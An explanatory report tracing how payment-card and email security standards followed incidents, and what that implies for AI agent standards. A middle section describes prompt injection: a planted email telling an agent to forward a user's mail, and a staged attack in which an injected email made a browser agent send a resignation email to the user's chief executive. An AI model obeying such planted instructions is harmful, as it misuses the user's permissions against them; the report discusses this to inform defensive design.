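# How security standards followed incidents in payments, email and software, and what that predicts for AI agents

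## Security standards, AI agents and how a standard is dated

A security standard is a published set of requirements, or a technical specification, that many organisations should follow to reduce a security risk. Card payments, email and software all depend on such standards. According to a familiar account, an industry agrees on common rules only after criminals have found a weakness and losses have mounted. This report examines whether that account is true of the past and whether it will also be true of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act in other systems on a person's behalf. The second question matters in practice because companies are already deploying agents while engineers are still writing the standards for them.

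People who work on agent security already argue from history, though they draw different lessons from it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity at the US standards agency NIST, wrote in its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* that early deployments of agents are "repeating a familiar pattern" of features first and security later. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if developers build AI into most applications as carelessly as they once built databases into websites. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for signing in without passwords, is more hopeful. He argues that the web came to rely on passwords because nothing better was available, whereas the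 means of securing agents already exist. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its work on agent standards on 28 April. Each of these arguments depends on a claim about timing, which is hard to check without first defining what counts as a standard, as harm and as late.

### Kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers documents that do different jobs. A technical specification describes in detail how programs must behave so that products from different makers work together. One example is OAuth, the common standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them in another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines its second version. It is an RFC, one of the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet protocols. SPF and DKIM, which mail servers use to check whether a message really comes from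 the domain it names, are also specifications. Developers have some incentive to follow a specification, since a program that gets the format wrong cannot exchange anything with the others. They don't have the same incentive to implement the security checks, because a server that skips a check on incoming requests will run well until somebody abuses the gap.

Other standards are lists of controls that an assessor audits. The best-known example is PCI DSS, the rulebook for organisations that handle payment card data. Its June 2024 version contains nothing on AI agents, as the payments developer Alejandro Revilla points out in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*. A more modest kind of standard is a shared naming scheme, such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public list that gives each known software flaw one identifier. CVE doesn't require anyone to fix a flaw, but it lets a software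 maker and a customer know that they are discussing the same one.

Finally, a reporting duty requires someone to tell an authority about a flaw or an incident by a deadline. Since 11 September 2026 the EU has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available, or within a month for severe incidents. They submit each report once, through a single platform, to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Such a duty creates a record of harm but does not prevent the incident that triggers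 it. Anyone dating a standard needs such records to tell whether it came before or after the harm.

### Guidance, requirements and enforcing parties

Voluntary guidance can read much like a requirement with a penalty. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance carries no fine for organisations that ignore it. Technical specifications sound even stricter because they use MUST and MUST NOT in capitals, but these words only define a correct implementation. A programmer who disregards them produces a non-conforming program and usually faces no other consequence.

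The consequence has to come from an enforcing party, meaning an organisation that can fine, charge or cut off those who ignore a standard. Card networks do this through their contracts with banks, which in turn have contracts with shops. A large mailbox provider can reject mail from senders who do not comply, or make it less visible. Regulators have legal powers, which under the Cyber Resilience Act are exercised by national market surveillance authorities. The bodies that write standards mostly lack such powers; the IETF, for example, cannot fine anyone. The FIDO Alliance comes a little closer because it certifies products, but a missing certificate hurts a vendor only when a buyer or network requires one.

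A voluntary text can gain force once the authorities that impose penalties use it to interpret the law. On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on the Act. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) tells manufacturers to expect the surveillance authorities to consult that guidance to interpret the rules consistently.

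### What an agent does, and where security enters

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act in other systems as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, which generates text by predicting it piece by piece. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes how an agent takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes the results, may act, and returns a response. It can fetch more material several times before it finishes.

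Suppose Maria has a meeting in Lyon and asks her AI agent to find the dates in her email and then book a train and a hotel. The agent has to search her mailbox, check her calendar, compare fares and pay, each in a different company's system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used specification for connecting AI models to tools and data. With it, developers don't have to build a separate connector for every pairing of model and tool. The mailbox and the booking site each offer an MCP server, and the agent's software, the MCP client, communicates with both in the same way.

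Login is the first difficulty, because the mail service must identify who is making a request. Maria could simply give the agent her password, and Fisher and Galluzzo report that people now commonly do. Hardt had already listed the problems with giving a password to any outside program. The program must store the password, typically in readable form, and it gains far more access than its task needs. Maria cannot withdraw one program's access without changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. Agents add a further problem, because the mail service may be unable to distinguish Maria from her agent.

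OAuth replaces the shared password with delegated permission. The agent's software sends Maria to a sign-in page that the mail provider trusts, where she approves a particular request, such as reading messages but not sending them. The provider's authorization server then issues an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime, and the agent presents it with each request. MCP builds on OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to check that each token is meant for it and to reject any other, so the token for the booking site doesn't work at the mailbox. If the agent later needs a wider permission, for example to pay as well as to search, the server should return an error that names the missing scope, and the client can then ask Maria to approve it.

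How much this protects Maria depends on the scopes people choose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar bot that can see all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Ordinary OAuth deployments often assume a fairly short interaction, but the Agentic AI Foundation observes that an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems and need new privileges along the way. Asking Maria to approve every step can stop her approval from protecting anyone, because of what Fisher and Galluzzo warn is consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" by reflex.

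Suppose an attacker sends Maria an email with an instruction to forward her recent mail to an outside address. This is prompt injection, text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C explains that it works because a language model receives Maria's request and the attacker's email as one run of text and predicts what should come next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI staged such an attack on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, an automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox, and the agent, which was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, sent a resignation email to the user's chief executive.

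An attacker who works this way does not need to steal a password or forge a token, because the hijacked agent misuses the permission it already has to send mail. Standards for login and permission can therefore limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they do not stop the hijacking, and David C thinks it quite possible that nothing ever will completely. He recommends designing systems to limit the damage instead, and he likes a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, Maria's agent could not pay for anything while reading mail from strangers. The rule is appealingly simple, but it gets in the way here, because the agent has to take the dates for her trip from somebody else's email and use them to make a booking.

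If the hotel turns out to be in the wrong city, somebody will need logs to work out whether Maria, the agent or an intruder chose it. David C suggests that developers may need to record the model's full input and output along with its use of tools, partly because failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still practising. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent could log its actions and intent in a form that nobody can alter undetected, and how to tie each action to a human authorisation. Neither is easy, and the six agencies caution that a hijacked agent's log entries appear legitimate because it acts under a trusted identity, which delays discovery.

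Login, permission, prompt injection and logging could each get its own standard, at different times and enforced by different parties. The question of when agent security standards will arrive therefore needs a separate answer for each.

### Five dates

A single standard has five dates worth distinguishing: the first serious harm, the first specification, the common specification (the version most of a field agrees on), the first requirement with a penalty, and use by a majority of those the standard covers. These dates can be far apart, as an invented example shows. In it, parcel lockers open with a code that the courier texts to the customer.

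| Date | What happens | Year | Years since first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | A gang intercepts codes and empties lockers across a city | 2001 | 0 |
| First specification | One locker maker publishes a safer design | 2003 | 2 |
| Common specification | The makers merge three rival designs into one | 2006 | 5 |
| First requirement with a penalty | The largest courier stops delivering to lockers without it | 2010 | 9 |
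| Use by a majority | More than half of all lockers have it | 2013 | 12 |

How long the standard took depends on which dates are used. An engineer might say two years, because by then a remedy was in print. The makers' association would probably say five. A customer whose parcel vanished in 2012 would find both answers absurd. The courier, counting from its own ultimatum, could say three. All of them have the facts right, so someone who wants to show that standards are quick, or hopelessly slow, can pick a pair of dates to suit. The periods also cover different kinds of work, since designing a remedy took two years and getting rivals to agree took three. For the next four years the common remedy existed but no one had to use it. That was the longest delay in the case, and it had little to do with engineering.

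Some of the dates also need judgement. If a student had demonstrated the interception at a conference in 1999 and stolen nothing, that would have been a warning, not a harm. "Majority" could mean most lockers or most parcels, and if the largest courier carries 60% of parcels, the majority of parcels might be reached years before the majority of lockers. When victims keep quiet, the first recorded harm is later than the real one, so the response looks faster than it was. Laws have several dates too. The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, its reporting duty began in September 2026, and most of its other obligations start on 11 December 2027. The reporting requirement therefore dates from 2026.

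### Reactive, proactive and settled

A standard is reactive if its common version appeared after the first large recorded harm from the weakness it addresses, and proactive if its common version appeared before any such harm. The locker standard is reactive because the industry agreed on a common version five years after the thefts. It would still be reactive if the first maker had published its design in 1999, because that design would not yet have been the common version. Calling the standard reactive does not imply that nobody foresaw the problem or that the thefts caused the agreement.

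A settled standard is one that an enforcing party requires and that most of those covered follow. The lockers reach that point in 2013. Popularity alone does not make a standard settled. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the protocol's software development kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, and called MCP the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. It may well be the standard for connections, but that does not make its security standard, because the protocol leaves authorization optional and download counts do not show whether developers turned it on.

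People disagree about what moves a standard from one date to the next, and five views merit serious attention. The first is that a standard takes hold when whoever bears the losses can use contracts to push the cost onto the firms able to prevent them. The second is that a specification stays optional until the few companies that handle most of the traffic turn away those who ignore it. The third is that shared names and reporting should come first, since defenders can hardly coordinate repairs to flaws they have no common way to identify. The fourth is that engineers can recognise a weakness early and agree on a remedy before anyone suffers a large loss. The fifth is that the precedents are a poor guide to agents, because a language model does not reliably separate its instructions from its data, so there is no single flaw for a specification to close.

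## The view that losses and contracts produce standards: payment cards

Payment cards are the best case for the view that a standard takes hold when whoever bears the losses can bind everyone else by contract. A shop that lets thieves copy its customers' card numbers may lose very little, because the thieves use the numbers elsewhere. The banks that issued the cards and the shops where the thieves use the numbers lose money, so the careless shop has little reason of its own to improve. But it can hardly trade without accepting cards, and to accept them it has to sign a contract whose terms the card networks set. The networks can write security rules into that contract without waiting for a law or for millions of shops to agree.

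If this view is right, we should expect rules for AI agents to come early where an agent pays by card, because the same contracts apply there. The card networks have already begun to write such rules. Rules should come late where an agent only reads someone's mail, because nobody harmed by a leaked mailbox has a contract with all the firms that could have prevented the leak.

The economic reasoning comes from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks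 had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely when the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers if protection fails.

The four countries differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the burden of proof. But the European banks were spending more on security, which counts against the idea that they simply lacked the money for it. Anderson also discussed attacks in which thousands of hijacked home computers flood a website with traffic. The owners of those computers might pay $100 for software to protect themselves, but probably not even $1 to protect Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the cost to the operators of the networks that send the traffic, because they can put pressure on their own customers. Card networks came to use a similar method, with banks as the intermediaries.

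### From a stolen customer list to a common rulebook

In December 1999 a man who called himself Maxus told the parent company of CD Universe, an online music shop, that he had copied its customers' card numbers. The shop had served more than 300,000 customers, according to Time's *Extortion on the Internet*. When it refused to pay a $100,000 ransom, he posted up to 25,000 of the numbers on a website, as CNN's *Rebuffed Internet extortionist posts stolen credit card data* (2000) reported on 10 January. Cartomancy Labs' *A Funny Thing Happened on the way to the PCI Forum*, an essay by someone who worked on card security requirements before 2004, uses the case to argue that other merchants and the card issuers absorbed the fraud from such a breach, whereas CD Universe would have had to pay for prevention by itself.

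Visa announced ten security rules for online sales on 9 August 2000. Merchants had to install a firewall, encrypt stored data that was accessible from the internet, replace default passwords and report any suspected loss of card data. Visa could fine merchants that refused, cap their sales through its network or expel them from it, according to Reuters' *Visa Sets Net Security Measures* (2000). The sums involved were still small. Online purchases made up about 2% of Visa USA's $724 billion volume in 1999, or about $14.5 billion. Fraud in sales where the merchant never sees the card cost 15 to 20 cents per $100, and the rate for online sales was usually higher. At 20 cents, a year's online fraud comes to about $29 million.

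Visa expected the online share to reach 10% by 2003. It also told Reuters that it wanted to strengthen consumer confidence and head off government regulation. The losses that led Visa to act were therefore mostly ones it expected later, and the prospect of regulation may have mattered as much as any theft.

Accounts differ on when Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program began. According to Worldpay's *PCI DSS history*, Visa announced it in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001. Van Oosten's *The History of PCI Security* dates its introduction to 2000. These dates are compatible if Visa announced a plan in 1999, described the rules in 2000 and began to enforce them in 2001. In that case, the work may have started before anyone outside CD Universe knew about the theft, so it is hard to argue that this one incident caused the programme.

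By the deadline of 1 May 2001, the ten rules had become twelve, and a merchant had to follow them to keep accepting Visa online. eWeek's *Credit-Card Firms Bump Up Security* (2001) reported that Visa then began assessing its top 100 online merchants, which accounted for 70% of its online business, and testing smaller ones at random. MasterCard was preparing its own programme, and Discover and JCB also introduced theirs. A merchant that took every card had to satisfy several sets of rules.

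Visa and MasterCard agreed on common requirements in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004), dated 15 December, is version 1.0. On 7 September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa gave the standard to a new body, the PCI Security Standards Council, but kept the power to punish. Visa still manages enforcement for its own cards, according to its *Security Standards* page.

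| Date | What happened | When | Time since first harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | Theft from CD Universe | December 1999 | 0 |
| First specification | Visa announces ten rules | August 2000 | 8 months |
| First requirement with a penalty | Visa's deadline for online merchants | May 2001 | 17 months |
| Common specification | PCI DSS version 1.0 | December 2004 | 5 years |
| Use by a majority | Large US merchants only | Between December 2006 and March 2009 | 7 to 9 years |

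The starting point is a matter of judgement. Van Oosten repeats a figure of more than $750 million in online fraud losses at two card brands between 1988 and 1999. That can't all be online fraud, because there was almost no online shopping in the first half of the period, but it does suggest that serious losses came before CD Universe. An earlier starting point would lengthen every interval in the table, but PCI DSS would still be a reactive standard.

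Visa could threaten merchants with penalties before the card networks had a common standard, because it already had its contracts and did not need its rivals' permission. The networks took another three and a half years to agree on PCI DSS. That standard kept the twelve-requirement structure of Visa's programme, so engineering probably explains little of the delay.

### How the duty reaches a shop

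An ordinary card payment involves the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer, the bank that handles card payments for the merchant. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2017), the card network's agreement with each acquirer requires the acquirer to make merchants accept the network's operating rules. Those rules require compliance with PCI DSS and with the network's own testing and investigation procedures. If a merchant does not comply, the network fines the acquirer, which can recover the money through its contract with the merchant.

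The twelve requirements cover firewalls, default passwords, stored data, encryption in transit, antivirus software, secure applications, access by business need, individual user IDs, physical access, logging, testing and a written security policy. Their central aim is to stop merchants from keeping the data on a card's magnetic stripe, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. Merchants that store the card number must make it unreadable, for example by encrypting it. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the crafts chain Michaels, told a US House hearing on 31 March 2009 that the twelve requirements contained more than 220 sub-requirements (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

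The depth of the audit depends on the merchant's size. The largest merchants hire a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm that the Council trains and approves to inspect systems on site. The Council also approves scanning vendors, which probe systems from outside. Smaller merchants assess themselves, and Visa (2004) issued a questionnaire for those it classed as Level 3. The merchant chooses and pays its assessor. Anderson had criticised a similar arrangement in Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products in which the vendor pays the laboratory and the customer relies on the result.

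### Fines, discounts and early compliance

Two years after version 1.0, most large merchants still did not comply. In December 2006, Visa put compliance at 36% among Level 1 merchants, which had at least six million Visa transactions a year, and 15% among Level 2 merchants, which had at least one million. Visa had imposed $3.4 million in fines in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, according to insideARM's *Visa USA Pledges $20 Million in Incentives*. It then offered up to $20 million in incentives to the acquirers of its 1,200 largest merchants, which accounted for about two-thirds of its US volume. It would also charge acquirers $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each of these merchants that had not passed an assessment by late 2007. From October 2007, acquirers would no longer get lower rates on interchange, the fee they pay to issuers, for sales at merchants that did not comply.

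The top fine comes to $300,000 a year. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the 2009 hearing, said compliance could cost the largest merchants up to $18 million a year. A retailer comparing only these two figures would have paid the fine. The interchange rates were probably a stronger incentive than the fine, since a difference of 0.05 percentage points is worth $500,000 on $1 billion of card sales. Retailers also risked expulsion, and Jones told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a retailer like Michaels could not survive without taking Visa.

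Even so, Visa softened its 30 September deadline because so few large retailers had obtained certification, according to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*. The article also reported that Visa had turned to incentives because the threat of fines was having little success. By March 2009, however, about 90% of large US merchants had validated their compliance, as had 80% of US service providers (the companies that process card data for others), according to Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud control and investigations. Majka thought the service providers were motivated chiefly by Visa's public list of those that had passed.

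A rise from 36% or less to about 90% in just over two years is strong evidence that a network can get large firms to submit to an audit. It is weaker evidence about the millions of small shops, which mostly certified themselves, and it does not show that firms kept their controls working after the audit.

The figures in Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) come from draft reports written some months before the annual assessment was due. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so a failure at this stage usually meant that an organisation had let a control lapse.

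| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In the best year, barely more than half of the organisations had every control in place, but on average they were never missing more than 7.7% of their controls. The two measures differ because missing a single control, such as a firewall review, makes a company non-compliant. The collapse in 2023 also needs caution because the samples were apparently small. The published percentages for that year fit a sample of about 63 organisations, nine of which had every control in place, and those for 2022 fit a sample of about 34. Verizon attributes part of the fall to preparations for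 version 4.0 of the standard, for which it gives a final deadline of 31 March 2025.

By the definition used here, PCI DSS is settled among large merchants if "follow" means passing the yearly assessment. If it means keeping every control in place all year, the standard was settled only in 2016 and 2017, and only among the organisations in Verizon's sample.

### Breached firms and their certificates

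Breaches tested the standard within months. Jones recalled a card company telling him that thieves had stolen Michaels' card data. He spent a week searching for an intrusion, until a payment processor announced a breach of more than 40 million card numbers and the calls stopped. The processor was almost certainly CardSystems, whose breach became public in June 2005, six months after version 1.0. Sullivan noted in *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* that a later breach at another processor, Heartland Payment Systems, exposed 130 million card records. Heartland had been on Visa's list of compliant service providers. Visa removed it after the breach, along with RBS WorldPay, which had also been breached.

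The supermarket chain Hannaford is the most awkward case. Intruders put malicious code on servers for all its stores and captured magnetic-stripe data as customers paid. Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and it received its PCI certification the next day.

The networks replied that a certificate describes a firm only on the day of its assessment. Robert Russo, the Council's director, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that no breached organisation had ever been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. Majka said the same of Visa's investigations, but acknowledged that a few of the victims had passed an assessment earlier. Large breaches continued after the hearing, including Target's in 2013, and the defence remained in use. In 2015 Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment*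 reported that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time.

How much this proves depends on how rare full compliance is in general. If compliance made no difference to a firm's risk and 80% of all firms were non-compliant at any given moment, the chance that ten breached firms would all be non-compliant would be about 11% (0.8¹⁰). For twenty firms it would be about 1%. A long run of such findings would therefore be evidence that compliance reduces risk, provided that investigators judged breached and unbreached firms in the same way. They can't quite do that, because an investigator who arrives after a theft knows how the thief got in and will nearly always find some gap when comparing what happened with over 220 sub-requirements.

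A finding about one control is more persuasive. In 2018 van Oosten told eWeek that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach had been meeting Requirement 10, which covers tracking and monitoring access, while 60.3% of the organisations that Verizon assessed in 2023 met it at their interim check. The years and samples differ, so the gap does not measure what monitoring achieves. But the gap is large, and an obvious reason is that a company that watches its logs has a chance of stopping intruders before they take many card numbers.

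Overall fraud rates are weak evidence that PCI DSS worked. Majka pointed out in 2009 that fraud was near its all-time low. But according to Reuters, fraud losses at Visa USA had already fallen from 18 cents per $100 in 1992 to six cents by early 2000, before Visa issued any of these rules. Something else was reducing fraud, so a later low rate cannot simply be credited to PCI DSS. A fair test would compare breaches at similar firms that differed only in their compliance, and the evidence from the hearing and from Verizon does not come close to that. Jones, a critic of the standard, thought that card data was safer than before PCI, but that it would probably have become safer without it.

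### Who paid for protection

Merchants had a different objection, that the networks had used the standard to move costs onto them. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation called PCI "little more than an elaborate patch" and a means of shifting risk away from banks and card companies. He said his members had spent billions of dollars on compliance programmes, sometimes scrapping good security systems for others that met the rules but weren't necessarily better. Bennie Thompson, the committee's chairman, complained of "check-box security". Clarke did not think the standard was worthless, but she wanted to dispel the idea that compliance alone keeps a company secure.

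Jones pointed out that merchants had to keep the same card data that the standard required them to protect. When a customer disputes a charge, the issuer may ask the shop for proof of the sale. The shop needs the card number to find that proof, and it loses the money if it cannot produce it. Jones suggested that the networks could instead return a unique approval code with every sale, which a shop could store safely because it would be useless to a thief. Hogan's federation had proposed in 2007 that merchants should no longer have to store card data, and said that the card industry dismissed the idea without addressing its merits.

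Jones's second example was encryption. PCI DSS did not require merchants to encrypt card data on private networks. Michaels wanted to encrypt it anyway, all the way to the bank, and spent three years asking to do so, but the banks would not accept encrypted transactions. Jones said that thieves had reportedly exploited this gap at Heartland and at the retailer TJX by reading card numbers as they moved through the system. If so, a weakness that the rule-makers left in their own part of the chain contributed to two of the breaches blamed on merchants.

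The two sides even disagreed about who bore the losses. Majka said issuers bore most of the cost of fraud, while Jones said retailers paid it through disputed charges, fees and penalties. According to InfoLawGroup's *The New Path to PCI Liability* (2008), issuing banks sued breached merchants to recover the cost of replacing cards, allegedly $20 to $50 each. At $20 a card, a breach of one million cards would mean a $20 million claim, more than sixty times Visa's top annual fine for one merchant. These lawsuits suggest that a good part of the losses did remain with issuers, since the banks would have had no reason to sue if the contracts had already made careless merchants pay in full.

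The best defence of the private system accepts that responsibility for preventing fraud is shared among many firms. Economists of law often want to place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*, a law review article, argues that card fraud has no such party, because prevention requires shops, processors, banks and networks to act together. Somebody has to assign each of them a task, and the article doubts that any public body has the information to do this better than the firms involved. It also predicted that a Minnesota law favouring issuers over retailers would add cost and uncertainty.

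They are probably right about information. Visa could see which merchants had the most transactions and aim its checks at them, and when fines proved too weak, it changed its incentives within months. But a network that knows where protection would be cheapest doesn't have to put the duty there. The approval code and the encrypted link would have cost the networks and banks money, and merchants had no contract that let them insist on either. Anderson's argument applies to the networks as much as to the shops. The networks promptly enforced controls on others but were slow to repair the parts of the system that only they could change.

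### Chip cards and the liability shift

The slowest of those repairs was adding a chip to the card. A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, so a stolen code can't be used for the next one. PCI DSS makes card data harder to steal, and chips reduce the value of data stolen from a shop's till. Chips do little to protect online purchases, where the customer types in the card number instead of using the chip.

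Networks introduced chips in Europe by changing who paid for fraud. From January 2005, the loss from a counterfeit card fell on whichever side, the issuer or the merchant's bank, had not adopted chips. The European authorities supported the change but did not legislate for it. By mid-2009, 72% of cards and 77% of shop terminals in the EU had been converted. Clarke told the hearing that losses on British card transactions fell by 67%, from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But British cards still carried a magnetic stripe, which thieves copied and used in countries without chip terminals. Counterfeit fraud against British customers rose by 46% between 2006 and 2007, while card fraud within the country fell by 32%.

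The United States was one of those countries. American Express was already issuing chip cards there in 2001, but the networks waited until October 2015 to shift liability in American shops. *A Shift in Liability for Credit Card Fraud* (Stein, 2015) explains that card issuers had traditionally been responsible for counterfeit fraud until then. Afterwards, a merchant that swiped a chip card because it had no chip terminal generally bore the loss if the card was fake.

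This liability rule differs from an audit in that nobody inspects the shop and there are no sub-requirements to interpret. A merchant with little fraud can keep its old terminal and accept the risk, while one with a lot of fraud has a reason to replace it quickly. The rule is close to what Anderson recommended, because the loss goes to a party that can prevent it. But *An examination of the fraud liability shift*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, warns that the rules dividing card fraud losses among consumers, issuers and merchants often have a main purpose other than reducing fraud across the system.

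The ten-year gap between Europe and the United States is the hardest fact for the contract view to explain. Visa and MasterCard had binding contracts in both places, and had used the American ones to impose PCI DSS. The most likely explanation is cost. A chip card cost about $2 to make, while a magnetic-stripe card cost pennies. Issuers had tens of millions of cards to replace, and merchants needed new terminals. Fraud losses of around six cents per $100 were small by comparison. European public authorities had also brought the banks and networks together around a common timetable, which no American regulator did. Contracts let the networks act quickly once they wanted to, but their own losses did not give them enough reason to act for another decade.

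## The view that the largest operators decide: email authentication

Anyone with a server can email anyone else without a prior agreement, so email has no equivalent of the contracts that card networks use to discipline shops. The view that the largest operators decide suits systems like this. If it is right, a remedy for forged mail should have appeared fairly soon but protected few people until the big mailbox providers began to require it. For AI agents, the decisive step would come when the companies that carry much of the web's traffic start rejecting automated clients that don't sign their requests.

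Email is a good place to test this view because domain owners publish their security settings in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find the servers behind a name. Researchers can count how many domains have adopted each standard and compare the counts from before and after the mailbox providers changed their rules.

### How a forged message gets through

Mail servers pass messages to each other through the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, whose basic design dates from the 1980s and includes little security. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that each message carries two sender addresses: the envelope sender, which servers use when they hand the message over, and the visible sender, which mail programs display in the "From" line. The protocol doesn't require either address to be true, or the two to match. Some mismatches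 are legitimate, for example when a shop sends its newsletter through an outside company.

Suppose an attacker sends Maria a message that appears to come from security@bank.example and asks her to confirm her password. Her mail provider can check it in three ways.

With SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain. Maria's provider checks that the connecting server is on the list for the domain on the envelope. If the attacker puts the bank's domain on the envelope, the check fails. But he can instead use his own domain and list his own server. SPF then passes, and Maria still sees the bank's name, because SPF does not check the visible sender.

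DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a digital signature. The sending server computes the signature from the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the signing domain publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with that domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The attacker cannot sign as the bank, but he can validly sign as his own domain or leave the message unsigned. If the message is unsigned, the provider cannot tell from DKIM alone whether the bank signs its mail.

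DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects both checks to the address Maria sees. A message passes if SPF passes for a domain that matches the visible sender's, or if it has a valid DKIM signature from such a domain. Under "relaxed" matching, mail.bank.example matches bank.example, while "strict" matching requires identical domains. If a message fails, the provider looks up the policy the bank has published. The bank can use "none" to request no action, "quarantine" to request that the message go to the spam folder, or "reject" to request that it be refused. The bank can also ask for reports on mail that uses its name.

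The following messages all show the bank as the visible sender.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, sent directly | Passes for the bank | Valid for the bank | Pass |
| Forged, with the bank on the envelope | Fails | No signature | Fail |
| Forged, with the attacker's domain on the envelope and in the signature | Passes for the attacker | Valid for the attacker | Fail |
| Genuine, forwarded by another organisation | Usually fails | Valid for the bank | Pass |
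| Genuine, from a bank employee to a mailing list that adds a footer | Passes for the list | Broken | Fail |

Legitimate mail runs into problems in the last two rows. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) describes a customer who has given the bank an alumni address. The university's server relays the bank's message to the customer's real mailbox, but SPF fails because that server isn't on the bank's list. The signature generally survives, so a bank with a reject policy must sign its mail and not rely on SPF alone.

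Mailing lists cause more damage. When a receiving provider rejects a list message, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and unsubscribe someone who did nothing wrong. List operators now get around this by putting the list's own address, or an altered version of the author's, in the From line. Engineers have spent a decade looking for a better method, but none has come into wide use.

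A reject policy is also only a request. Herr and Levine tell providers not to refuse a message solely because of one, and tell domains whose users post to mailing lists not to publish one, but they predict that few people will take this advice. Some providers accept messages despite a reject policy for their own reasons. In tests for *Forward Pass* (2023), a message forged to look as if it came from state.gov, which had a reject policy, still arrived in a spam folder. An attacker could impersonate thousands of popular domains with reject policies by combining this leniency with forwarding and users' personal lists of trusted domains.

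### Rival designs and a patent licence

The first SPF draft appeared in 2003, according to *The Evolution of Email Authentication*, a timeline by dmarcian, which sells DMARC services. Microsoft had a rival proposal, Caller ID for E-Mail. The IETF set up a working group, MARID, to produce one standard by August 2004. The group considered merging the two designs under the name Sender ID, but Microsoft had applied for patents on part of it. Internet News' *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise* reported that Microsoft was reluctant to disclose what the patents covered and wanted users to sign a licence.

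Developers of free software refused to deploy Sender ID under its licence. The Apache Software Foundation announced this on behalf of the makers of the spam filter SpamAssassin in an open letter of 2 September, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004). Two days later the Debian Project (2004), which produces a widely used free operating system, announced that it could not deploy Sender ID either. The working group's members could not read the patent applications, and their co-chair, quoted in Virus Bulletin's *IETF rejects sender ID* (2004), described a rough consensus that "the patent claims should not be ignored". AOL, previously Microsoft's biggest supporter on Sender ID, withdrew its support to continue with SPF, as Internet News' *IETF Shutters E-Mail Working Group* reported.

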